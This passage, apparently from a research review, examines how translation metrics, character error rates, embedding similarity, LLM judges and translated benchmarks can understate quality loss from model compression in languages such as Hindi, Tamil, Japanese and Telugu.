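| Malayalam | 84.1 | 70.1 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
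| Marathi | 71.9 | 72.9 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Hindi | 71.8 | 68.3 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

In native script, COMET agreed with the annotators better than any of the other five metrics in the study. Converting the text to Latin script lowered that agreement in all five languages, so conversion does not fix script bias. COMET's tokenizer seems to suit the native spelling better, since conversion raised Tamil's tokens per word from 1.32 to 2.35 times the English figure.

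In Marathi, romanization made COMET less sensitive to translation quality while barely changing its average score. Translations with the mildest errors lost 3.7 points and those with the most severe errors gained 2.6, so the gap between them shrank by more than six points. If compression turned some good translations into bad ones, COMET scores would fall less for the romanized text than for the original script.

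Salvin and Hingmire did not collect new ratings for the romanized text, so transliteration mistakes could account for part of the lost agreement. They argue that such mistakes would have hurt every metric, but BLEU and chrF hardly changed. That argument is incomplete, because the same transliterator processed both the translation and the reference. A mistake repeated in both would still match in a character-by-character comparison, even if it made the word unrecognizable to COMET.

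Script accounts for an estimated 22.9% of the variation in the native-script scores. Hindi and Marathi, which share the Devanagari script, scored about 13 points lower on average than the other three languages. Some of that gap may reflect worse translations, because annotators gave the worst severity grade to 535 Hindi and 661 Marathi translations, compared with 429 in Tamil, 64 in Malayalam and 35 in Gujarati.

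The proposed correction, COMET-QN, puts the scores from every language and script on a common scale:

corrected score = Q(rank / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of translations in one language and script, ranked from lowest to highest score. Q(p) is the score below which a share p of all native-script scores falls. With 1,399 translations, for example, the 700th gets the median native-script score. Across all languages and scripts combined, the correction raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.30 to 0.40. It cannot improve the correlation within one language and script, because it leaves the order of the translations unchanged. A further correction using information about the tokens recovered 17.1% of the lost agreement on average but made results worse for Marathi.

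COMET-QN assumes that translation quality is similar in each group, so it would erase a real difference between groups. If a developer measuring the effect of compression corrected the original and compressed models' scores separately, both sets would end up with the same distribution, and the average loss in quality would disappear. To avoid this, the developer would have to rank both models' translations together.

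### Counting characters

Character-based metrics can also exaggerate errors. Character error rate divides the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions by the length of the correct text. Standard software often counts code points, the units Unicode uses to store text, rather than graphemes, the units a reader sees as characters. The Hindi word किताब ("book") has three graphemes but five code points, because two of its consonants have vowel signs that are stored as separate code points.

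Suppose a program drops the first grapheme, कि, from a word with five code points and three graphemes. The error rate is 40% by code points, because two of the five are missing, and 33% by graphemes. If the program drops only the vowel sign, the rate is 20% by code points but still 33% by graphemes, because one visible character is wrong. Counting code points can therefore overstate one mistake and understate another, relative to counting graphemes.

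*grapheme-kit* (Nisfer, Kavindya and colleagues, 2026) compared error rates counted by code points and by graphemes on text that a program had read from images. In Telugu, the error rate was 3.38% by code points, the usual method, and 3.09% by graphemes, so the usual method overstated the errors by about a tenth. In Burmese, the code-point rate was slightly lower than the grapheme rate. The largest difference was in Tamil, at 5.48% by code points and 0.62% by graphemes.

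Counting graphemes instead of code points cannot by itself explain the Tamil result. On average, 1,000 Tamil code points form about 610 graphemes, so the two rates correspond to roughly 55 code-point errors and 4 grapheme errors. Each misread grapheme would have to cause about 14 code-point errors, far more than the number of code points it normally contains. The software also standardizes alternative encodings of the same Tamil and Sinhala letters before it counts graphemes. This step probably explains most of the gap, since those two languages had the largest relative differences.

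Cleaning text before scoring can also hide errors. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, note that the text-cleaning step used with Whisper, a speech recognition model, removes Indic vowel signs, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. They also had an LLM judge rate how much each error would hinder a reader. It rated a wrong accent in Spanish as almost harmless, but a wrong vowel sign or similar mark in Telugu as nearly as serious as a wrong letter. Readers checked the judge's ratings only in English, Vietnamese and Chinese, so the Telugu result needs confirmation.

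These distortions usually matter less when a developer compares two versions of a model in one language than when comparing losses between languages.

### Romanized answers in "The Invisible Gap"

Many people in India type Hindi, Telugu and Kannada in Latin letters. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to turn 142 English questions and answers into this romanized form. It scored the results with BGE-M3, a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The score measures how similar the lists are for the English original and the romanized answer, with 1 meaning identical.

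GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.790 and 0.786 on BGE-M3, but native speakers gave them 10.73 and 9.30 out of 12, mostly because GPT-5.5's answers sounded more natural and had a more suitable tone. All these answers were supposed to be in the Latin script, so non-Latin script alone cannot explain why an automatic metric fails to reflect differences that readers notice.

BGE-M3 scores shrink the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude by a factor of about 8 or 9 compared with human ratings. The difference covers 23% of the distance between the best and worst of the four models in the human ratings and 3% in the BGE-M3 scores. This comparison is fairer than the 357-fold underestimate that Sharma and colleagues report, which divides points on a 12-point scale by points on a similarity scale.

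Even that estimate is rough. The native speakers rated only 72 answers, an average of 18 per model, many of which the researchers chose because they were likely to contain failures, whereas the BGE-M3 averages cover all the answers. Each language had only one rater, who also received a reference score from Claude, one of the models in the test. The study compares different models, so it shows how a metric can miss a difference in quality, but it doesn't measure how much a metric would miss after compression.

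In 16 of 142 Telugu cases, Qwen3.5-35B returned the English text unchanged. Those copies scored a perfect 1.000 on BGE-M3, while its attempts at romanized Telugu averaged 0.67. If compression made a model copy English more often, its score could rise even though those copies would be useless to someone who had asked for Telugu.

To prevent this, Sharma and colleagues give a score of zero to English copies, empty answers, long repetitions and answers containing any native script. Under this rule, Qwen's Telugu average is 0.60. It would have been 0.67 if they had left out the 16 copies, and 0.71 if they had counted them as perfect. The rule is strict, since an answer with one stray Telugu letter scores zero, just like a blank one. It also doesn't detect stilted wording in the answers that pass.

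## Can an LLM judge see errors in a language it knows less well?

Unlike a similarity score such as BGE-M3's, an LLM judge reads the answer itself and can penalize it for sounding stilted, but only if it knows the language well enough to notice. When researchers add known errors to good texts, most judges react more strongly in English than in other languages. There is much weaker evidence that non-Latin scripts themselves make judges do worse.

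### What a judge has to do

A judge's prompt can include a rubric that describes good and bad answers, whether the judge scores one answer at a time or chooses between two. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, used a translation rubric with separate five-point scales for meaning, fluency and terminology. A 5 for fluency means native-like text with a natural tone, and a 3 means understandable but noticeably non-native text.

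To tell a 3 from a 5 in Japanese, a judge must interpret the answer correctly and compare its wording with what a native speaker would write. It must also apply the scale as strictly as it does in English. If a judge is equally lenient toward two versions of a model, the leniency cancels out when a developer compares them, but a judge that can't recognize clumsy Japanese understates the difference between them. In the formula for good-or-bad verdicts, (s − f)d, it catches fewer bad answers (a lower s), flags more good ones (a higher f), or both.

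### Errors added on purpose

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to damage a good text and see how far its score falls. Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with ten judges and seven languages in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*. They had GPT-4o alter titles and summaries in twelve ways, such as negating a statement or replacing a word with an uncommon one, and checked the results by hand. Each kind of change had 200 altered texts in each language. The judges scored the original and altered texts from 1 to 5.

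Most judges were more sensitive to errors in English than in any other language. The table shows how many points Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the strongest judges in the study, deducted. The last column gives the correlation between its scores and human scores on a separate set of answers.

| | Title: uncommon phrase | Title: negation | Titles, average of six changes | Summaries, average of six changes | Correlation with human scores |
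|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.34 | 3.05 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| French | 0.15 | 2.41 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| German | 0.17 | 2.07 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Hindi | 0.19 | 2.03 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Urdu | 0.17 | 2.76 | 1.01 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Bengali | 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Telugu | 0.13 | 2.00 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

On titles, the average drop was 19% to 35% smaller in the other languages than in English. A developer who used this judge to compare two versions of a model could therefore underestimate a loss outside English by a similar amount. But the judge did no worse in the four languages with non-Latin scripts than in French and German. The average drop was 0.93 points on titles and 0.20 on summaries in those four languages, compared with 0.91 and 0.11 in French and German.

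The kind of error mattered more than the language. Gemini deducted at least two points for a negated statement in every language, but at most 0.34 for an uncommon phrase. If compression makes a model's writing stiffer without changing its meaning, a judge like this may barely lower the score, even in English. The small deduction may be partly justified, though, since an uncommon phrase isn't always a bad one.

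The alterations may also have harmed the texts more in some languages than in others. GPT-4o had translated the original texts into the four South Asian languages, and any translations that were already awkward had less quality to lose. ChatGPT-3.5 showed a very different pattern from Gemini, with an average drop on titles of 1.20 points in Urdu, 0.79 in English and 0.34 in German.

Chang and colleagues found a clearer ranking when they compared the judges' scores with human scores for 500 answers in each language. Averaged over the ten judges, the correlation was 0.66 in English, 0.65 in German, 0.64 in French, 0.62 in Urdu, 0.60 in Hindi, 0.58 in Bengali and 0.52 in Telugu. The three Latin-script languages had the highest correlations, but they also have the most text, so this comparison can't separate the effect of script from that of resource level. Every language version of an answer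 also has the same human score in the dataset, so a poor translation would look like a mistake by the judge.

An earlier test suggested a weakness in two languages with non-Latin scripts. Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, shuffled 10% of the words in each text and checked whether GPT-4 lowered its score for how natural the text sounded. In Chinese and Japanese, the scores never fell on one writing task and rarely fell on another. The researchers suggest flexible word order might explain this, though that explanation fits Japanese better than Chinese. If the program split the text at spaces, there would have been little to shuffle, because neither language normally puts spaces between words.

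### Generous scores

Hada and colleagues' main experiment compared GPT-4's scores with over 20,000 human judgments of about 7,300 texts in nine languages. Three of the qualities they studied, including naturalness, were scored from 0 to 2. GPT-4 gave a 2 in most cases, even when annotators disagreed or gave a lower score. In Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, annotators disagreed in 26% of cases, and GPT-4 almost never gave a 0 or 1 in those cases.

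GPT-4's agreement with the annotators' majority verdict was 0.97 in English, 0.83 in Chinese, 0.82 in Czech and 0.78 in Japanese, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.98, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.91 respectively, so the gap between GPT-4 and the annotators was widest in Japanese. Czech uses the Latin script, so script isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4 had also written the texts, and most were good, which let a judge that nearly always gave full marks reach high agreement.

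This kind of leniency does reduce sensitivity. If a judge gives full marks to almost everything, s and f are both close to zero, so its scores hardly change when a model gets worse.

A steady shift in the scale is less harmful. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested for such a shift by scoring the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The average scores from four LLM judges differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew received the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish were among the lowest. Four reward models showed a similar pattern, giving higher scores to languages with less web text (rank correlation of −0.81).

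These results fit a language's resource level better than its script. GPT-4.1-mini, a newer judge in the study, was strictest in English, Korean and Japanese on one set of questions and in English, French and Japanese on another. Vietnamese, which uses the Latin script, was among the three languages it scored most generously on the second set.

Even constant leniency can hide a loss in quality when the developer uses a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 4 and compression lowers the score of a typical Hindi answer from 4.2 to 3.8. A fair judge would pass the original model's answer and fail the compressed model's. A judge that added half a point to every Hindi answer would score them 4.7 and 4.3 and pass both, so the pass rate would not show the loss.

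Zhou and colleagues found that the share of answers scoring above a common cut-off varied by up to 43 percentage points between languages. The judges and reward models still often ranked the better answer higher in over 90% of pairs. Adjusting the scores by a fixed amount for each language reduced the gap by 60.9% on average. The rest remained because leniency also varied from answer to answer.

The researchers linked the higher scores to uncertainty, since models gave better scores in languages where the text was harder for them to predict. Within a language, however, chat answers that were harder to predict mostly scored lower, as they should if odd wording counts against an answer. Had they scored higher, a compressed model might gain points by writing odd sentences.

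### The same answer in many languages

A judge should give the same verdict on the same answer whichever language it is in. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with five judges and parallel answers from five tasks, covering 25 languages in all. They treated a judge's verdicts in each language as if they came from a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

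κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of verdicts that agree. Pₑ is the share that would agree if each verdict were drawn at random from the overall mix of verdicts. Kappa is 1 when all verdicts agree and 0 when they agree only as often as random draws would.

Fu and Liu give an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values in their main table average only 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was usually the most consistent judge. Verdicts in Spanish and German tended to match those in English better than verdicts in lower-resource languages did. For Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics problems, agreement between Telugu and English was no better than chance, with a kappa of 0.002.

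Low kappa values can be misleading when a judge gives nearly everything the same verdict. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the reading-comprehension answers and had a kappa of 0.14. These figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages agreed about 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 had almost the same kappa on translations, 0.15, but it accepted only 53.6% of them and its verdicts agreed just 58% of the time. Mehrabi and colleagues also found that kappa fell towards zero in their data despite substantial raw agreement.

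A bigger limitation is that the test can't show whether judges miss errors. Fu and Liu used only reference answers, all of which the judges should have accepted. Every rejection was therefore a false alarm, so the test measures f but not s. A judge that accepted every answer, good or bad, would have had perfect accuracy.

A judge can also be more consistent on one dataset but more accurate on another. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports both measures for the same judge on several datasets. The judge's kappa, the measure of consistency, was 0.55 on a multilingual exam and 0.24 on a story-completion test, but it was right 56% of the time on the exam and 74% of the time on the story-completion test.

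Researchers can also test a judge without identical answers, by checking whether it ranks the same models in the same order in each language. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. These languages are related to one another, distant from English and written in the Latin script. The settings were the same in each language, but the conversations differed. GPT-5-mini then scored 100 conversations per model in each language.

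The models ranked similarly for grammar, readability and fluency in all three languages. For coherence, Chung and Freienthal report almost no relationship between the languages' rankings, and they conclude that judges can't be trusted to assess it without checks in each language. Their own averages don't support this, because GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest in all three languages, followed by Llama 3.3 70B and then Mixtral, and only the bottom two models clearly changed places. They also describe the Finnish and Hungarian coherence rankings as stable in an appendix.

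The fluency results are encouraging because GPT-5-mini evidently distinguished between better and worse Estonian. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average scores it gave in Estonian ranged from 1.04 for Command R to 2.35 for GPT-4.1-mini, while in English all six models scored between 2.94 and 3.00. Three native speakers also rated 100 Estonian conversations. They gave an average fluency score of 2.11 and complained of phrases that felt translated from English. There are no human ratings in Finnish or Hungarian.

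### Choosing a judge and a prompt

The choice of judge usually matters more than the wording of the prompt. Mehrabi and colleagues compared nine prompting strategies with four open judges in 27 languages and collected over a million scores. The judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores and the prompting strategy for 1.2%. Their interaction accounted for another 5.6%, because a strategy that raised one judge's scores could lower another's.

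Writing the instructions in the language of the answer raised the average score Gemma 3 27B gave by 0.83 points and lowered the average Aya Expanse 32B gave by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's scores fell by 2.16 points. Most of the answers were human-written references, so these are changes in leniency and don't show which prompt helped a judge find errors.

One study compared four LLM judges' scores with human ratings of about 12,500 machine translations involving 11 African languages, nearly all written in Latin letters. Correlations ranged from 0.22 for Aya to 0.46 for Gemma, both with instructions in the local language. Telling the judge to act as a professional translator gave an average correlation of 0.40 across the four judges. Asking it to translate the answer into English before scoring gave only 0.27, perhaps because an English translation can keep the meaning of a clumsy sentence without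 its awkward wording.

Some changes meant to improve LLM judges made little difference or made them worse. Fu and Liu found that larger models were not reliably more consistent, although asking GPT-4o to explain its scores raised its kappa on reading comprehension from 0.25 to 0.32. They also recommend a majority vote of three open judges. The vote usually did better than the least consistent of the three, but in eight of ten comparisons at least one judge alone did better than the vote. Chang and colleagues found that adding a reference answer to the prompt usually lowered a judge's correlation with human scores.

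Extra training helped much more. When Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on scored answers in English alone, the correlation between its scores and human scores rose from 0.49 to 0.79 in English, from 0.33 to 0.53 in Bengali and from 0.31 to 0.52 in Telugu. Training it on Bengali answers instead of English ones raised the Telugu correlation to 0.67. The English answers can't have taught the model much Telugu, so its original weakness in Telugu was probably due in part to difficulty applying the scoring criteria.

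Stronger judges also tend to have smaller gaps between languages. The correlation for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B was 36% lower in Telugu than in English, compared with 13% lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are old as of December 2026, and today's leading models may well do better, but newer judges can still be biased. Qwen3 32B was one of the newest judges tested in the study by Zhou and colleagues, and its average scores differed by as much as 1.28 points between languages.

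### Comparing two answers directly

Pairwise comparison works well for detecting degradation because the developer already has two answers to each prompt. The judge can compare them without deciding what a score of 3 means for an answer in Hindi.

It can still understate a loss by choosing the wrong answer. Let w be the share of comparisons in which people prefer the compressed model's answer, and let a be the probability that the judge makes the same choice as people. Leaving ties aside, the judge will report a win rate of

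a·w + (1 − a)(1 − w)

This multiplies the win rate's distance from 50% by 2a − 1, which equals s − f when s = a and f = 1 − a. For the 42% win rate behind the 16.0% drop in Japanese, a judge that agreed with people 90% of the time would give a win rate of 43.6%, or a drop of 12.8%. At 80% agreement, the win rate would be 45.2%, or a drop of 9.6%.

Accuracy above 90%, which Zhou and colleagues report in many of their results, therefore looks high enough to detect a substantial loss in any of the languages they tested. However, each of their pairs contained one answer that people had chosen and one they had rejected. A model and its compressed copy often write very similar answers, and a judge will probably be less accurate when the difference is small.

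The judging method also mattered in Indian languages. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that in the PARIKSHA study (Watts et al., 2024), LLM judges agreed less with people when scoring answers directly than when comparing them in pairs, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Agreement was also lower for answers that depended on cultural knowledge. Bengali and Odia each have their own script, but the survey also classifies both as low-resource, so the lower agreement in these languages could again be due to either the script or the lack of resources.

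Pairwise judging was also the method in the 2024 quantization study, where GPT-4's average loss was close to the human raters'.

### How often researchers check their judges

The same survey examined 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge's judgments with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language. In eight, they did not check the judge directly, and in the other two they tested only whether it was consistent. GPT models served as judges in 26 of the papers and were the only judges in ten.

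The figure of 23 overstates how thorough the checking was, since checking a single language was enough to count. One team built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without a direct check used judges in low-resource languages. One of these, on Nepali, justified using GPT-4o by citing earlier work on the model's language coverage.

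Ideally, a check in the target language would measure s and f separately for the original model and its altered copy. Correlation with human scores is a weaker test, because a judge can rank very good and very bad answers correctly and still miss the small differences that compression causes. The survey recommends having people rate at least a small subset of the answers. Developers can also use these ratings to correct the judge's estimate.

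## What do translated tests and translated-sounding answers hide?

Even a judge with perfect Japanese will miss damage that the test questions don't reveal. Many multilingual benchmarks are translated from English, which can spoil individual questions and narrows what the test covers. Some LLM judges also tend to accept translated-sounding text, so they could overlook a compressed model's drift towards English phrasing.

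### How questions go wrong

Professional translators produced MGSM, the set of 250 mathematics problems that Marchisio and colleagues used in 2024, but *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found many errors in it. One German question asks how many girls are in the scouts, when the English asks how many are not. In another, "5 less" became "5 times less". Some mistakes did no harm, as when "Tuesday" became "Thursday" and most models still inferred the intended meaning.

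Faults in the English original carry over into every translation. Peter and colleagues changed 22 of the 250 English questions (8.8%), mainly to remove ambiguity, but one had the wrong answer in its key. In that question, Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah, and the task is to find their total pay after both get a 40% raise. The correct total is about $99,077. The key had $95,200, which would be right if Lylah had earned 30% less than Adrien.

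The usual scoring program also misread some correct answers. It read the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2 and did not match Bengali digits with the answer key. The table shows accuracy before and after the researchers corrected both the questions and the program.

| | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, corrected | Gemma 3 27B, original | Gemma 3 27B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.6% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
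| French | 80.0% | 98.4% | 86.8% | 98.0% |
| German | 93.6% | 99.6% | 92.0% | 97.2% |
| Swahili | 95.2% | 98.4% | 86.4% | 91.6% |
| Russian | 95.2% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| Japanese | 91.2% | 100.0% | 85.6% | 93.2% |
| Chinese | 94.0% | 100.0% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| Telugu | 92.4% | 99.6% | 85.6% | 93.6% |
| Bengali | 94.4% | 99.2% | 45.2% | 91.2% |

GPT-5 gained most in French, which uses the Latin script, and more than half of that gain came from reading numbers correctly. Changing the scoring program alone raised Gemma's Bengali score to 86.4%. The corrected scores are near-perfect partly because the researchers retranslated questions that most strong models had failed and revised them until models could solve them.

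Machine-translated tests need more correction. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, translated the 14,000 MMLU questions with Google Translate and asked people to check samples in 15 languages. The reviewers edited 36.9% of the translations they checked. Many edits only improved the wording, so this is not an error rate. The 2024 quantization study also used Google translations of MMLU, but without this editing.

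Two audits cover EU20, a set of five English benchmarks that its developers translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) found missing text in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Of its 10,042 questions, 327 had empty answer options in at least one translation. The options are often sentence fragments, which DeepL seems to have had trouble translating. Most of these questions were intact in most languages, so only 0.5% of all the translated HellaSwag items had missing text. In MMLU, the figure was 0.2%.

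Errors of meaning are much more common. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to mark translation errors in three of the EU20 benchmarks and compared eight models' results. A model's chance of answering correctly was 6 to 8 percentage points lower when a translation contained at least one marked error, after allowing for whether the model had solved the English version. GPT-5.2 found such errors in 63% of cases, which implies an average loss of about 4.3 points. These are correlations, and GPT-5.2's markings only partly matched professional translators'.

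### How much a faulty question can hide

Faulty questions lower a model's score, but they have much less effect on the difference between two versions of the model. Suppose that a share u of the questions is unanswerable, and that both versions score at chance on them. Then

measured fall = (1 − u) × true fall

If 15% of the questions are unanswerable, a true drop of 10 points appears as 8.5. For a loss to look ten times smaller, 90% of the questions would have to be unanswerable, and none of the audits found a share close to that.

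The relative change is even less affected. On a four-option test, a true fall from 70% to 60% would appear as a fall from 63.25% to 54.75%, a relative loss of 13.4% instead of 14.3%. On a mathematics test, where a guess is almost never right, the relative loss would not change. Correcting the Japanese MGSM questions raised GPT-5's score by 8.8 points, so roughly 9% of them may have been impossible to get right. If the same was true in the 2024 study, the 4-bit model's 5.0-point loss in Japanese mathematics was 5.5 points on the answerable questions, and the relative loss was still 7.9%.

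Faulty questions could even make a loss look larger, because a strong model can guess that "Thursday" should be "Tuesday", but its compressed copy may not be able to.

Thellmann and colleagues also estimated how the eight models would rank without translation errors, and the order hardly changed. They conclude that the errors penalize all the models almost equally. However, their regression used the same coefficient for translation errors in every model, so it was unlikely to produce a different ranking and cannot rule out that errors hurt a weakened model more than the original.

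### What translated questions leave out

Translated questions could hide a larger loss if they avoid the situations in which a weakened model fails. A Japanese office worker who asks for help with an apology to a client needs the right honorifics, which a physics question translated from English doesn't test. If compression damages a model's command of idiom, register or local knowledge more than its physics, the translated test will miss most of the harm.

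Suppose a fifth of real requests depend on such local content, and compression lowers scores by 20 points on those and 2 points on the rest. The average loss is 5.6 points, but a translated test that leaves out the local requests shows a loss of 2. Leaving them out understates the harm far more than a few faulty questions would. For the true loss to be ten times the measured one, though, compression would have to lower scores on the local requests by 92 points, so missing content probably can't explain a tenfold gap by itself.

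MMLU has little local content for most of the world. Singh and colleagues had people review 2,850 of its English questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that needed geographic knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. A question about US law still tests knowledge of US law after it is translated into Korean, so Korean law remains untested.

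The researchers also compared how 14 models ranked on different parts of the test. An average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions, compared with 3.4 on the others. Some of this difference is to be expected. The culturally sensitive set has noisier scores because it is smaller, with 792 questions compared with 2,058, and it also contains far more humanities questions.

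### Native and translated tests compared

*MultiLoKo* (2025), by Hupkes and Bogoychev, compares questions written locally for 31 languages with questions translated from English. The same model's scores on the two sets differed by up to 22 points in some languages. Using machine translation instead of human translation lowered models' average scores by 2% to 34%. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on whether and how the test was translated, but these results do not show whether a translated test would also miss a decline.

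*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), by Wu, Wang and colleagues, compares benchmark scores with votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between models' answers. For Chinese, scores on CMMLU, an exam written in Chinese, had a correlation of 0.68 with users' votes, while scores on two translations of MMLU had correlations of 0.47 and 0.49. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out that the analysis did not control for the general strength of the models. CMMLU also asks different questions, so its higher correlation may come from its subjects as well as its language.

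Questions originally written in a language do not guarantee a good test of it either. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that scores on two multilingual benchmarks followed scores on English tests of similar skills and correlated poorly with users' preferences. One of them, INCLUDE, draws on exams from the countries where people speak each language. Scores on round-trip translation, in which a model translates a text into another language and back, correlated with users' preferences at 0.94. Unlike a multiple-choice exam, this task requires the model to write in the language.

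*A Fair Comparison without Translationese* (Enomoto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) made a more controlled comparison by changing only the instructions. Three models received tasks written in languages including Japanese, Korean and Chinese, with instructions either machine-translated from English or in natural wording that native speakers had polished. The translated instructions led to lower average scores in 10 of 12 comparisons. On a task that asked for a simpler synonym, they lowered scores by 5 to 7 points, partly because the Japanese translation left out a number from the instructions.

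Translation made those tasks harder, but it can also make a test easier. Thellmann and colleagues cite Choenni and colleagues (2024), who found that machine-translated tests may overestimate models' abilities, especially in low-resource languages. Translation errors may therefore lower scores, while English-like wording may raise them.

None of these comparisons included a compressed model. To test the idea directly, researchers would have to give a model and its compressed copy both native and translated questions, matched for subject and difficulty. No such experiment appears to have been published.

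The 2024 quantization study can't show how much translated tests hide, because the internal prompts that people rated were also translated from English. Japanese raters still reported a large loss on those prompts, so translation alone can't explain why the benchmarks showed so much less. If native prompts are harder for a weakened model, the human ratings may have understated the loss too. According to Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, later work by Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues at Cohere and Google showed that traces of translation in prompts can distort evaluation results. They recommend writing prompts in the target language wherever possible.

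### Judges and translationese

Native prompts won't help if the judge doesn't mind translated-sounding answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested whether LLM judges favour translationese, the traces that translation leaves in a text. They took 200 items in each of 30 languages from Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. For each item, they used a translation program to make a back-translation, the product of a round trip through another language. GPT-4o chose between the reference text and the back-translation, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted only the verdicts that stayed the same:

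bias severity = consistent verdicts for the back-translation / all consistent verdicts

If GPT-4o's verdicts were consistent on 160 of 200 pairs and favored the back-translation in 40 of those 160, the bias severity would be 25%. The researchers found little bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones.

A judge that guesses at random would have a bias severity of about 50%. A score of 25% means that the judge preferred the reference text three times out of four, and a rise from 10% to 40% could mean only that the judge was worse at telling the reference text from the back-translation. Only a score clearly above 50% would show that a judge preferred back-translations overall.

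The study describes the reference texts as human-authored, but most of them are probably translations too. As *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) notes, Belebele's passages come from FLORES-200, whose texts professional translators translated from English. Zhang and colleagues also say in an appendix that the references include high-quality translations. Outside English, GPT-4o was therefore mostly choosing between a human translation and a machine back-translation. The test did not measure how GPT-4o would treat text originally written in Japanese or Amharic.

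The researchers also used Aya, a set of instructions with answers from fluent speakers, and XL-Sum, a set of news summaries. In one version of these tests, they added a factual error to the back-translation, so that choosing it was clearly wrong. The table shows the bias severity on Aya for their base model, from the Qwen3 family, and for two judges they trained from it. One had ordinary fine-tuning, and the other, DIBJudge, was trained to reduce the bias.

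| | Script | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 4.5% | 5.8% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 4.9% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 8.9% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| Telugu | Telugu | 13.8% | 14.8% | 8.5% |
| Vietnamese | Latin | 17.3% | 19.2% | 7.1% |
| Zulu | Latin | 33.8% | 46.4% | 20.1% |
| Irish | Latin | 35.0% | 34.8% | 20.8% |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 37.6% | 20.1% | 22.5% |
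| Yoruba | Latin | 47.2% | 45.3% | 28.3% |

Script does not explain these results. Among the ten low-resource languages in the Aya test, the base model's severity averaged 36% in the four that use Latin letters and 22% in the other six. In Yoruba, the model's choices were close to random even though one of the answers contained an error.

### Closeness to English and predictability

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why a judge might favour translationese. Models learn mostly from English, so they may treat text that resembles English internally as better. To measure this resemblance, the researchers compared a text's internal representation in each layer of a model with the average representation of English text:

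closeness to English = average over layers of cos(h, c)

h is the text's representation in a layer, and c is the English average. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Judges chose the back-translation more often when it was closer to English than the reference was. But an appendix reports the opposite relationship for the same measure, so this part of the evidence is less clear than the main text suggests.

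The other proposed cause is predictability. Many multilingual models also train on translated or artificial text, which may make typical translation patterns seem likely to them. The researchers measured how surprising a text was to a model that had already seen its English translation:

surprise = −(1/T) × Σ ln P(token | English translation, earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens. If the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.5 for the back-translation and 0.4 for the reference, their surprise values are 0.69 and 0.92, and the ratio is 0.76. A ratio below 1 means the back-translation is more predictable than the reference. When judges preferred back-translations, the ratio tended to be low.

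These are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that the bias is hard to trace to particular training data. Predictable text is also often better text, so a judge that scores it higher isn't always wrong.

### How this bias could hide damage

If compression makes a model's Japanese more like English in word order and word choice, a judge that favours such phrasing could prefer the compressed model's answers because of a fault that readers dislike. This is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues did not test compressed models.

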